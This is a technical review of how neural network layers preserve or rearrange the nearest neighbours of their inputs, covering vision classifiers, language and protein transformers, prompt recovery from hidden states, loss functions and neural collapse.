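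Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the early rise comes from removing variation in brightness, and tested this on MNIST. A small network trained on the original digits showed no early rise. They then added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels, which reduced the estimated dimension of the inputs from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, and the estimated dimension now rose in its early layers before falling.

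The drop from 13 to 3 cannot reflect the true dimension, because the images varied in one more way than before. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains the effect. Multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured dimension to one, whatever the true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the early rise cannot be a rise in true dimension either. Almost all standard layers are Lipschitz, meaning they never increase a distance by more than a fixed factor, so they cannot increase the dimension of the data. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead closely follow how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

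The early rise therefore suggests that the first layers reduce the dominance of a few directions, including brightness, much as whitening does. Whitening can replace most of the nearest neighbours but is still reversible, so the rise isn't evidence that the layers erase information. The later fall is harder to interpret. If the true dimension fell, some layer would have to squeeze certain differences without limit, because a map that limits both stretching and squeezing preserves the true dimension. But the estimates don't reliably track the true dimension, so they can't establish that any layer does this.

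### Brightness and contrast in single neurons

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) directly measured what individual neurons respond to. They sampled 250 neurons from each layer of VGG-16 and showed the network 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they estimated the mutual information between its activation and a property of the part of the image the neuron receives, such as average brightness or contrast. They sorted the activation and the property into 20 bins each, and divided the mutual information by the entropy of the property.

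Information about brightness fell steadily with depth, and training greatly reduced it from the first layer onward. Muratore and colleagues explain that trained filters have positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so brightening a whole patch hardly changes their output. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and then fell, ending below its level in an untrained network. Information about the direction of the strongest edge peaked in the fifth convolutional layer.

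To separate the effects of training and network design, the researchers kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random weights after it. Contrast information then kept growing through the random convolutional layers, so training causes its decline in the fully trained network. Information about edge direction fell sharply even with random weights, though less than in the fully trained network. The design therefore causes part of the drop, probably because neurons in deeper layers receive input from larger parts of the image.

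Muratore and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from four areas of the rat visual cortex, made while anaesthetised rats were shown ten objects in 38 views each. The estimated dimension rose from the first area to the third and fell slightly in the fourth. Earlier work on the same recordings had found that single neurons carry progressively less information about brightness and contrast from the first area to the fourth. This similarity supports the idea that the rise in estimated dimension and the suppression of brightness are linked, but the evidence comes from only four areas and relies on the same kind of dimension estimate.

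However, information in single neurons can fall even if the whole layer keeps it. Muratore and colleagues note that the data-processing inequality does not apply to their single-neuron measure. Contrast information rises in the early layers by this measure, which the inequality would rule out for whole layers. Suppose brightness accounts for 1% of each neuron's variance and shifts every neuron in the same direction, while the other 99% is independent across neurons. Brightness then accounts for 99% of the variance in the average of 10,000 such neurons. A linear decoder can therefore read brightness from the layer even though each neuron carries almost no information about it.

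### Models with other training goals

If classification training suppresses brightness and contrast because the classes don't depend on them, training for other tasks should affect such properties differently. Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared four large models in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. ViT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, learned to classify images. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel.

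Mahaut and Baroni measured edge density, colour warmth and texture in 2,000 images. For each property, they formed three groups of 100 images, with the highest, middle and lowest values. They calculated the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to at least one of the same nine groups as the image. This share would be 15.2% by chance, and it was above 48% in the early layers of all four models. It fell considerably in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

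This is evidence that the training goal affects which similarities a model's late layers preserve. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because DINOv2 has more than three times as many parameters as either classifier. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that the classifiers "discard" low-level information. The neighbour counts don't establish this, because the late layers may still contain information about edge density or colour in directions that contribute little to distance.

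Differences in information imbalance support the same conclusion. The closest neighbours in an early layer of iGPT were almost unrelated to those in a late layer of DINOv2, with an imbalance of 0.92. From the late layer of DINOv2 to the layers of iGPT, the imbalance was 0.6 or lower. DINOv2 also groups images by meaning in its late layers, so its neighbours reflect both kinds of similarity. In iGPT, grouping by meaning is strongest in the middle of the network. The thesis found the same pattern with ImageNet labels, where iGPT's label overlap reached 0.35 at layer 20 and fell to zero by the end of the network.

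ConvNeXt changed less smoothly than the other models. For some classes, linear probes identified the class accurately at one layer, poorly at the next few, and accurately again later. If each layer depends only on the one before, information that reappears must have been present in the layers between, in a form that the probes could not detect. But some of these jumps may be noise, because Mahaut and Baroni tested the probes on a held-out 10% of ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class.

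### Erased or rearranged

The evidence favours rearrangement over loss of information in the early layers. The first convolution of LeNet-5 separates most pixel neighbours even though a decoder can normally reverse it, and evening out the variance would change neighbours without losing any information. *Readout Representation* (2025) also reports faithful reconstructions of photographs from the early to middle layers of VGG19, another convolutional classifier. However, this result may not hold for ResNet152, and a reconstruction that looks faithful may still have lost fine detail.

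Erasure is more plausible near the output. ResNet152 averages each 7 × 7 grid into a single number, and no later layer can restore the arrangement of the original 49. This reduction alone doesn't show how much of the photograph is lost, though. Natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the 2,048 averages could in principle still distinguish them all.

It is easy to test whether layer 34 has erased information about a photograph's average brightness or only rearranged it. One could train a decoder to predict the brightness from all the layer's activations, then check it on photographs it has not seen. High accuracy would show that the layer has only rearranged the information. Low accuracy would be weaker evidence that the layer has erased it, since a more powerful decoder might succeed.

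## What happens in language models and other transformers

Text has no natural counterpart to pixel distance. Researchers must therefore choose a substitute for the raw input before they can track a text's nearest neighbours across a language model's layers, and the meaning of the overlap depends on that choice.

### What counts as the input

The most direct measure of the distance between two prompts of equal length is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their tokens differ. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) uses it to study how far representations move when tokens change. But the Hamming distance is a poor way to find neighbours. Suppose two unrelated texts of 100 tokens have a 1% chance of agreeing at any given position. Then 37% of pairs agree nowhere, 37% agree at one position, and almost all distances lie between 96 and 100, so most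 distances in a sample of thousands of texts are tied. Inserting one word at the start of a text also shifts every later token, so a near-copy can be as far away as an unrelated text.

Most studies therefore start inside the model. A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. Some models add a second list that encodes the token's position. If the analyst represents each text by its last token, the starting point depends only on that token and perhaps its position, so texts of equal length that end with a full stop have the same starting point. Later layers bring in the rest of the text through attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. Overlap with the last token's embedding can fall because the representation has gained information about the rest of the text. This doesn't violate the data-processing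 inequality, because the added information comes from the other tokens.

The average of all token embeddings reflects the whole text but not its word order. If each word is one token, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, even in models that add a position vector to each embedding, because the two sentences fill the same three positions. Overlap with this average mainly measures whether texts with similar vocabulary stay close together.

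Cheng and colleagues used an early layer as the reference, which includes some context but misses any change before that layer. Comparing each layer with the one before it avoids having to define the input, but it gives only a rate of change. As in ResNet152, these rates don't determine how many of the original neighbours remain.

The last token also reflects more of the text at some depths than at others. Acevedo and colleagues measured this in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, using information imbalance, the directional score based on ranks. In the first layers, the last token's neighbours barely predicted the neighbours of a token five positions earlier. The link was strongest between about 60% and 90% of the way through the network.

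### How fast neighbours change

Research on large transformers starts with *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, by Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023). They studied iGPT and ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They averaged each block's representations over all tokens and compared the averages using Euclidean distance. In the smallest iGPT, averaging reduced each image's representation from 524,288 numbers to 512.

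| Overlap between adjacent blocks | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 25,299 proteins | about 0.5 | above 0.9 in the larger models | lower again |
| iGPT, 90,000 photographs | about 0.7 | about 0.9 | lower again |

The early phase covers roughly the first 40% of the network, and the estimated intrinsic dimension peaks there, as it does in ResNet152. The rates for transformer blocks are not directly comparable with those for single layers of ResNet152, because each block contains several operations.

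Jiang and colleagues made a similar measurement on text. Their 31 models include 25 embedders, which produce a single vector per text for tasks such as search, and six base language models. For up to 500 texts from each of 30 tasks, they found the 20 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and computed the Jaccard index between adjacent layers. They then subtracted the average for the first third of the layers from the average for the last third:

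| Model type | Number of models | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|
| Embedders built on encoders, where tokens receive information from both directions | 13 | +0.015 |
| Embedders built on decoders, where tokens receive information only from earlier ones | 12 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | +0.121 |

In decoders, neighbours become more stable towards the final layers. The encoders, which Jiang and colleagues describe as nearly flat, are so only on average. The difference is negative in seven encoders and positive in six, and ranges from −0.20 to +0.17. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pooling, because Jiang and colleagues combined each model's tokens in the way its developers recommend where possible.

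A layer can keep almost all neighbours and still be necessary. Jiang and colleagues tested this in five models on three tasks by skipping the layers with the most stable neighbours, without retraining. Skipping 5% of the eligible layers this way lowered scores by 9.5% on average, while skipping the same share at random lowered them by 4.8%. When 20% were skipped, the average losses were 15.5% for the most stable layers and 12.1% for random ones. A few severe failures affect these averages, and at 5% the median losses were practically equal. Still, stable neighbours did not indicate that a layer was redundant. For example, a layer that only rotates its input keeps every cosine neighbour, but the next layer's weights fit the rotated coordinates and would fail on the original ones.

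### What neighbouring inputs have in common

If neighbours change between layers because each layer scrambles them in its own way, independently trained models should not agree on the new neighbours. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on 24 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each of 2,048 web texts by its last token and found its 10 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. By chance, the expected overlap is 0.005 and values above 0.02 are practically impossible.

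One example is a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours. These texts covered unrelated subjects, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared no neighbours with layer 10, but shared six of ten with layer 40 of the Gemma model.

In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more neighbours in common than layers at different depths. This was true even for pairs that included Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Nearby layers resemble each other anyway, so Wolfram and Schein tested whether this alone could produce the pattern. They cut each table of overlaps into blocks of 5 × 5 layers and reassembled the blocks at random 100,000 times. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005, so the resemblance between nearby layers is unlikely to explain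 the pattern. The neighbours therefore change in a similar sequence across the different models.

The shared features can be superficial. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, early and late layers grouped strings that had the same last few characters, such as "Uc". This is consistent with their use of the last token, whose representation starts from the end of the text. Middle layers did not group the strings this way, and they also agreed less across models for these strings.

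In the protein models, the middle layers grouped proteins by superfamily, which is hard to see in their sequences. Valeriani and colleagues measured label overlap for 10,256 proteins from 288 superfamilies, with k = 10. They excluded neighbours from the same family, so that matches had to be distant relatives, which have similar structures but very different sequences. The overlap rose from almost zero at the embeddings to about 0.8 in the middle layers, then fell to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For photographs, with k = 30, iGPT's label overlap peaked about 40% of the way through the network, and the peak was higher in larger versions of the model (0.15 in the small, 0.27 in the medium and 0.35 in the large). In a preliminary test on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, label overlap for sentence sentiment also peaked at an intermediate layer.

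The middle layers can have a high overlap with superfamilies and still keep information about the sequence. ESM-2 predicts the masked amino acids at the end, and each block computes its output only from the previous block's output. Any detail the prediction needs must therefore pass through the middle layers, even though the distances between averaged representations there mainly reflect ancestry.

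Translations offer a way to separate meaning from wording. Acevedo and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels through DeepSeek-V3, each pair in English and one other language. They removed the last two tokens, which were always punctuation. They then asked whether sentences that are neighbours in English have translations that are neighbours in the other language. Agreement was highest in the middle layers. For English and Italian, the neighbourhood overlap at its best layer depended strongly on how they represented a sentence:

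| Representation of the sentence | Highest overlap |
|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.1 |
| Last 20 tokens, joined into one long list | about 0.2 |
| Last 20 tokens, averaged | about 0.4 |

Using only the last token, instead of averaging over tokens, would have given a quarter of the agreement. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it removes differences in word position that don't affect meaning. They also argue that overlap understates the agreement because it has a sharp cut-off at k. Measured by information imbalance, English and Italian predicted each other equally well in the middle layers, but in the last quarter of the network English predicted Italian better than Italian predicted English.

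They repeated the analysis with photographs and human-written captions, combining five captions for each photograph. They compared one DeepSeek-V3 layer, about 60% of the way through, with every layer of each image model. The table gives the lowest imbalance in each direction:

| Image model | From captions to photographs | From photographs to captions |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| iGPT | 0.40 | 0.60 |

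A value of 0.10 means that photographs whose captions are nearest neighbours are, on average, within the nearest 5% of the sample in DINOv2. Captions leave out most of a photograph's detail, so the low value shows that distances in this layer of DINOv2 depend mainly on what people mention in captions. DINOv2 reached its lowest value in its last layer, but iGPT reached its lowest about 40% of the way through the network, near the peak in its label overlap.

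### Recovering the prompt

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely have different last-token representations rests on four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head per block, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, meaning that around every point a power series reproduces them exactly. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because of its kink at zero.
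- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so no single setting has a positive probability.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Von Strauss extended the argument to individual layers. For each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same representation whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every prompt a different representation. The embedding of the last token is an example of the first case, since it ignores the rest of the prompt. Von Strauss also points out that real training doesn't strictly meet the argument's conditions, because computers round numbers and developers often clip gradients. Tests on trained models are therefore needed.

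Nikolaou and colleagues compared the representations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, about five billion pairs. They counted two representations as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through. They also took the ten prompts with the closest representations and added every possible next token to each. In Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none were identical. Von Strauss found that the representation vectors get longer with depth and that the separation stays roughly constant after correcting for this, so the growing distances don't mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

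To recover a prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues use the representations of all its tokens at one layer. Each depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the search can proceed one token at a time:

1. Try tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first representation.
2. Keep that token, and try tokens in the second position until one reproduces the second representation.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

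Recovering a 20-token prompt one token at a time takes at most about a million attempts with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. Gradients indicate which tokens to try first. In the successful test on 100 GPT-2 prompts, ten of which were random token sequences, recovery took 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took more than an hour per prompt.

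The success of Słowikowski and Majewski's slower method depended on how widely it searched. It made most of its mistakes on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens, and recovered words with more specific content almost perfectly.

Llama-3.1-8B provides the clearest real case of neighbours changing while the input remains recoverable. The text about ice climbing had completely different neighbours at layers 10 and 30. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same representation at any layer they tested in this model. In a test on a version with weights rounded to 4 bits, they also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, which nobody could have predicted from the neighbour lists alone.

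Wolfram and Schein compared the representations of last tokens, while the recovery method needs the representation of every token. The theorem implies that the last token's representation alone is enough in principle to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to do this to future work. The theorem doesn't cover averages over tokens. It does apply to untrained models with random weights, so injectivity can't explain why trained models group texts by meaning in their middle layers.

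Rounding can give different prompts the same activations, depending partly on whether it is applied to the weights or to the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no prompts that coincided. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. All prompts stayed distinct at 8 bits, but a small number coincided at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights changes the network slightly, but its activations can still take many values. Rounding the activations moves them onto a grid, where close neighbours can become identical.

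Von Strauss proves that rounding can't merge any prompts if the grid's step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between two representations and d is the number of neurons. For the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, with m = 0.129 and d = 4,096, this guarantee holds for steps below 0.002. Coarser steps may also keep all prompts distinct, since two prompts merge only if they round to the same value in every coordinate.

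Von Strauss found that, for the pairs of prompts hardest to tell apart, the distance between representations per changed token shrinks as prompts get longer, which leaves less room for error. Nikolaou and colleagues tested recovery on prompts of up to 200 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

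## How the loss function and the labels change what is kept

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the task requires. The late layers of DINOv2, iGPT and the two classifiers preserved different similarities, but these models also differ in size and design. More controlled studies change only the loss or the labels, but most compare a layer with the labels or with another network, so they provide only indirect evidence about input overlap. Doimo and colleagues measured input overlap directly, as did Hryniowski and Wong, but both groups did so only in networks trained to classify.

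### What each loss rewards

A classifier turns the representation r in its last hidden layer into one score per class, z = Wr + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The usual loss is softmax cross-entropy. For an image of class t, it is

L = −z_t + log Σ_c exp(z_c),

which falls as the correct score rises above the others. Squared error instead gives every score a fixed target, such as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

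Both losses depend on an image only through its scores and its label, so neither rewards the network for keeping differences between images of the same class. Squared error penalises any such difference that changes the scores, but some differences don't change them. ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152, computes 1,000 scores from the 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer, so those activations can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score.

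Contrastive losses work on pairs of inputs. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (2023) describes SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. It makes two altered views of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. For views i and j of the same image, the loss is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_m exp(s_im/τ)],

where s is the cosine similarity between two representations, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum covers all other views in the batch. Reducing this loss moves the two views together and every other image away, including images of the same class. The network therefore has a reason to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, except for properties that the alterations change.

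Supervised contrastive learning also pulls together the representations of different images of the same class. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes it as a competition between attraction and repulsion. Because the attraction acts within classes, the loss does not reward the network for keeping differences between images of the same class.

An autoencoder has an encoder that computes a representation of the input and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that representation. Its loss measures the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

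| Loss | What reduces it | Reason to keep differences within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on labels | A higher score for the correct class than for the others | None |
| Squared error on labels | Scores close to fixed targets | None |
| Supervised contrastive | Images of one class close together, other classes far away | None |
| SimCLR | Two views of one image close together, all other images far away | Yes, except for what the alterations change |
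| Reconstruction | A rebuilt image close to the original | Yes, if the differences affect enough of the pixels |

A small change to the decoder's target can reduce the need to keep input detail. *Representation Learning by Reconstructing Neighborhoods* (2018) trained a network to output one of an image's neighbours instead of the image. The network's outputs still resembled the inputs but varied less within each class than those of an ordinary autoencoder.

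### Equal reconstruction, different neighbours

A reconstruction loss favours representations from which the input can be recovered, whether or not they preserve its nearest neighbours. Suppose a linear autoencoder computes WEx from an input x, where E is the encoder and W the decoder. If V is any invertible linear map, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But V can stretch the representation, like the plane in the earlier example, and so change which points are nearest neighbours.

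*From Plato to Aristotle* compares the neighbour lists of pairs of linear autoencoders trained from different random starting weights. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs agreed within the chosen tolerance at any finite sample size. With weight decay, they agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. The effect may be weaker in ordinary networks. Contrary to the paper's prediction, all 96 pairs of networks with a linear output stage and 250,000 training images agreed on their neighbours even without weight decay.

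The loss function can explicitly include the preservation of neighbours. *Local Distance Preserving Auto-encoders using Continuous k-Nearest Neighbours Graphs* (Chen, van der Smagt and Cseke, 2022) makes preserving local distances the main objective and accurate reconstruction a constraint.

Research on autoencoders also measures neighbour overlap with the input directly. *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) compares models by the share of neighbours in the representation that are also neighbours in the original data, averaged over values of k from 10 to 200. *Topological Autoencoders* (2019) uses trustworthiness and continuity, which also account for the neighbours' ranks. Both papers compare training objectives only among autoencoders, so they don't show how replacing reconstruction with classification would change the overlap.

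### Neural collapse

Networks trained on labels can go much further than the labels require. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers with cross-entropy after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They used three families of convolutional networks and seven datasets, and trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Four things happened in the last hidden layer:

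- Representations of the same class moved towards their class average.
- The class averages became equally long and equally far apart in angle, measured from the overall average.
- The classifier's weights for each class lined up with the average for that class.
- The classifier came to choose whichever class had the nearest average.

Together these are known as neural collapse. Only the shrinking within classes directly threatens the order of neighbours there.

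Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that if the loss and its gradient are both small in a three-layer network with very wide hidden layers, variation within classes must be small too. They also proved that an idealised form of training with squared error reaches such a state.

In practice the collapse is often incomplete. *The Sign Code* (2026) trained fully connected networks of many widths and depths on photographs of house numbers for 80 passes through the data. In most of these networks, representations still varied more within classes than between classes. *Flat oceans* (2026) found that how much representations concentrate depends on the activation function and the layer. Studies disagree about whether the collapse extends to images outside the training set, so an overlap measured on training images may not hold for new ones.

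### The overlap left after complete collapse

A layer that keeps only the class can still have an input overlap above chance. Suppose each class has n inputs, k is at most n − 1, and the classes have collapsed completely. Let h be the label overlap in the input space.

1. In the layer, all k neighbours of an input belong to its class.
2. Of its k neighbours in the input space, hk belong to its class on average.
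3. If the order within the class is random, each of these hk inputs has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the layer's list.
4. The two lists therefore share hk × k/(n − 1) inputs on average. Dividing by k gives

overlap = h·k/(n − 1).

For MNIST digits, h is about 0.78, so with k = 10 and n = 100 the overlap is 0.08. The sample has 1,000 images across ten classes, so the chance level is 0.01. The overlap is eight times the chance level even though the layer keeps only the class, which provides 3.3 of the 10 bits needed to identify an image.

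If the layer separates the classes perfectly but keeps the original order within each one, the overlap is h, because an input loses only its neighbours from other classes. In this example, a layer that separates the classes perfectly would score 0.08 if the order within classes is random and 0.78 if it is intact. An analyst can estimate the lower value, without assuming complete collapse, by shuffling the representations within each class and recomputing the overlap.

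The formula also shows that input overlap can rise towards the output. If a middle layer's neighbours are unrelated to those in the input, its overlap is about 0.01. A later layer that groups the digits by class would have an overlap of 0.08, even though it can't contain any information that the middle layer lacks. For photographs the rise would be much smaller, because few pixel neighbours share a class. In the ImageNet sample, with k = 30 and n = 300, even an h of 0.10 would give an overlap of 0.01.

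### Structure inside collapsed classes

Representations within a collapsed class need not be arranged at random. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The last-layer representations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

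To test how much of the original labelling survived, the researchers split each merged class in two with a clustering method that used no labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. Once they had matched each group to a class, the classifier identified the original classes of new images with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

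Neighbour overlap can detect such structure even when it is very small, because the measure does not depend on the overall scale of distances. Suppose we merge the MNIST classes in pairs, with 100 images per original class. If each merged class collapsed completely and the order of neighbours within it were random, the overlap would be 0.04 to 0.05, depending on how many pixel neighbours come from the partner class. If the network still separated the original classes, the overlap would remain 0.08.

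The distinctions preserved in this experiment were mainly between very different kinds of object. The separation was weaker when Yang and his co-authors used the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which contain similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but remained separate from buses and trains. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

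### Nine losses compared

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight times each. Some objectives were different losses, and others added a penalty or random noise to cross-entropy. They compared the networks' layers using linear CKA and found consistent differences only from about block 13 of 16 onwards. Block 13 is the last block before the feature maps shrink to a 7 × 7 grid. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports an abrupt change of neighbours at the corresponding point in ResNet152, layer 142.

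The earlier blocks may still have different neighbours, because linear CKA can be high even when the overlap is near zero, as in the example with animals and objects.

In the last hidden layer, they measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes)/(average distance overall),

using cosine distance. They then tested the same layer on eight other datasets, including foods, birds and cars. One test trained a linear classifier on the representations, and the other classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. The last two columns of the table are averages over the eight datasets.

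| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76% | 64% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.43 | 75% | 62% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.60 | 71% | 58% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 66% | 53% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 48% | 39% |

Across all nine objectives, those that separated classes more had lower linear accuracy on the other datasets (rank correlation −0.93). The same pattern appeared within a single loss, cosine softmax, when its temperature was raised from 0.04 to 0.08. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and linear accuracy on car models fell from 45% to 26%.

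This is good evidence that the loss affects how much detail irrelevant to the training labels can be decoded from the last hidden layer. It is only indirect evidence about input overlap, because two images of the same car model may be far apart in pixel space. The results also don't apply to the whole network. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the weights on each new dataset, average accuracy was 86.2% for networks first trained with cross-entropy and 85.6% for those first trained with squared error.

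### Two contrastive losses

Losses that appear to reward the same thing can also produce different neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* compares InfoNCE, the type of loss that SimCLR uses, with a spectral contrastive loss. In a simplified model with a finite set of inputs, both learn the same similarities as the number of training examples grows. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under InfoNCE and t its temperature, the squared distance under the spectral loss tends to

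2(1 − exp(−D/(2t))).

This function always increases with D, so the two learners have the same neighbour lists even though their distances differ. Simulations confirmed this, but only with very large samples. With up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million) examples, no pair of learners agreed on the order of all the distances among eight test inputs. With 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), 94 of 96 pairs did.

Trained image networks did not behave as the model predicted. With 500,000 images, even the lists of nearest neighbours differed between the two networks in all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks. Two layers with different neighbour lists can't both preserve all the input's neighbours, but they may preserve the same fraction of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show which loss gives the higher input overlap.

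### Mixing the classes on purpose

A training objective can also act on the neighbours in hidden layers directly. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, used a measure closely related to label overlap. For each input i in a batch, they computed

p_i = Σ_(same class) exp(−d_ij²/T) / Σ_(all others) exp(−d_ij²/T),

where d_ij is the distance to input j and T sets how quickly the influence of distant inputs fades. If T is small, p_i is close to 1 when the nearest neighbour shares the input's class and close to 0 when it doesn't. The soft nearest neighbour loss is the average of −log p_i, so a high value means that the classes are mixed.

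In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, mixing between classes fell sharply at first, then increased during training in every layer except the last. Good classification therefore didn't require the earlier layers of the block to keep increasing the separation between classes.

Frosst and his co-authors then rewarded mixing in the hidden layers while still training the output to classify. Average test accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. They report that the hidden representations formed clusters that cut across classes. A network can therefore classify accurately even when label overlap in a hidden layer is low. Label-based measures can't show whether the new clusters resemble those in pixel space.

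### Untrained networks as a control

Part of any change in neighbours comes from the network's design and would occur without training. An untrained network, with random weights, shows how large that part is. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) ran images through untrained versions of 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared some structure with each other, but it differed strongly from the structure trained networks learn.

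*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) describes how each layer of a random, fully connected network multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by roughly the same factor, which depends on the variance of the weights. Distances shrink with depth when the variance is small and grow when it is large. At the edge of chaos, which lies between these two cases, small distances stay about the same.

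Multiplying every distance by the same factor wouldn't change any neighbours. However, larger distances shrink more than small ones even at the edge of chaos. Let ε₀ be 1 minus the correlation between two inputs. For smooth activation functions and very wide layers, the value after ℓ layers is about

ε_ℓ = ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ),

where κ depends on how strongly the activation function curves.

| Initial difference ε₀ | After κℓ = 2 | After κℓ = 20 |
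|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0083 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.048 |

The order stays the same in every column, so inputs of equal length would keep their neighbours in an infinitely wide network. In a real network, random variation between layers disturbs the distances. Once very different pairs are almost equally far apart, small disturbances can reorder them.

Caesar measured this by sending 128 pairs of inputs, from nearly identical to unrelated, through random tanh networks. The output differences retained a steady amount of information about the input differences until their range had shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. That amount depended on the ratio of width to depth. For 40 layers, the fitted formula gives about 2.0 bits per pair at width 512 and 0.8 at width 64. ReLU networks transmitted less.

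These figures are also indirect evidence, since they measure the similarity of pairs, not lists of neighbours. They don't show that the network loses the inputs, since a random tanh network almost surely keeps them distinct. The number of neighbours a random network loses depends on its width, depth and weight variance, so the best control for a trained network is the same network with its initial weights.

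### Wrong and random labels

Umar and colleagues used random weights as a control for the effect of labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, replacing some of the correct labels with random ones. They then compared the layers by information imbalance on 2,000 test images.

In networks with many more parameters than training images, training on clean labels and training on moderately noisy labels produced almost equivalent neighbours in the last hidden layer. In small networks, layers trained on noisy labels were slightly more informative than those trained on clean ones, perhaps because noise made training less likely to settle on a poor solution.

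Label noise mainly affected the class scores. With clean labels, neighbours in the last hidden layer also had similar scores, but with noisy labels they often didn't. Umar and colleagues call this a loss of information. However, the hidden layer completely determines the scores, so a high imbalance from the layer to the scores shows only that the final weights amplify small differences between neighbours. A loss would appear as a high imbalance from the scores to the layer, just as a loss of input information appears as a high imbalance from a layer to the input.

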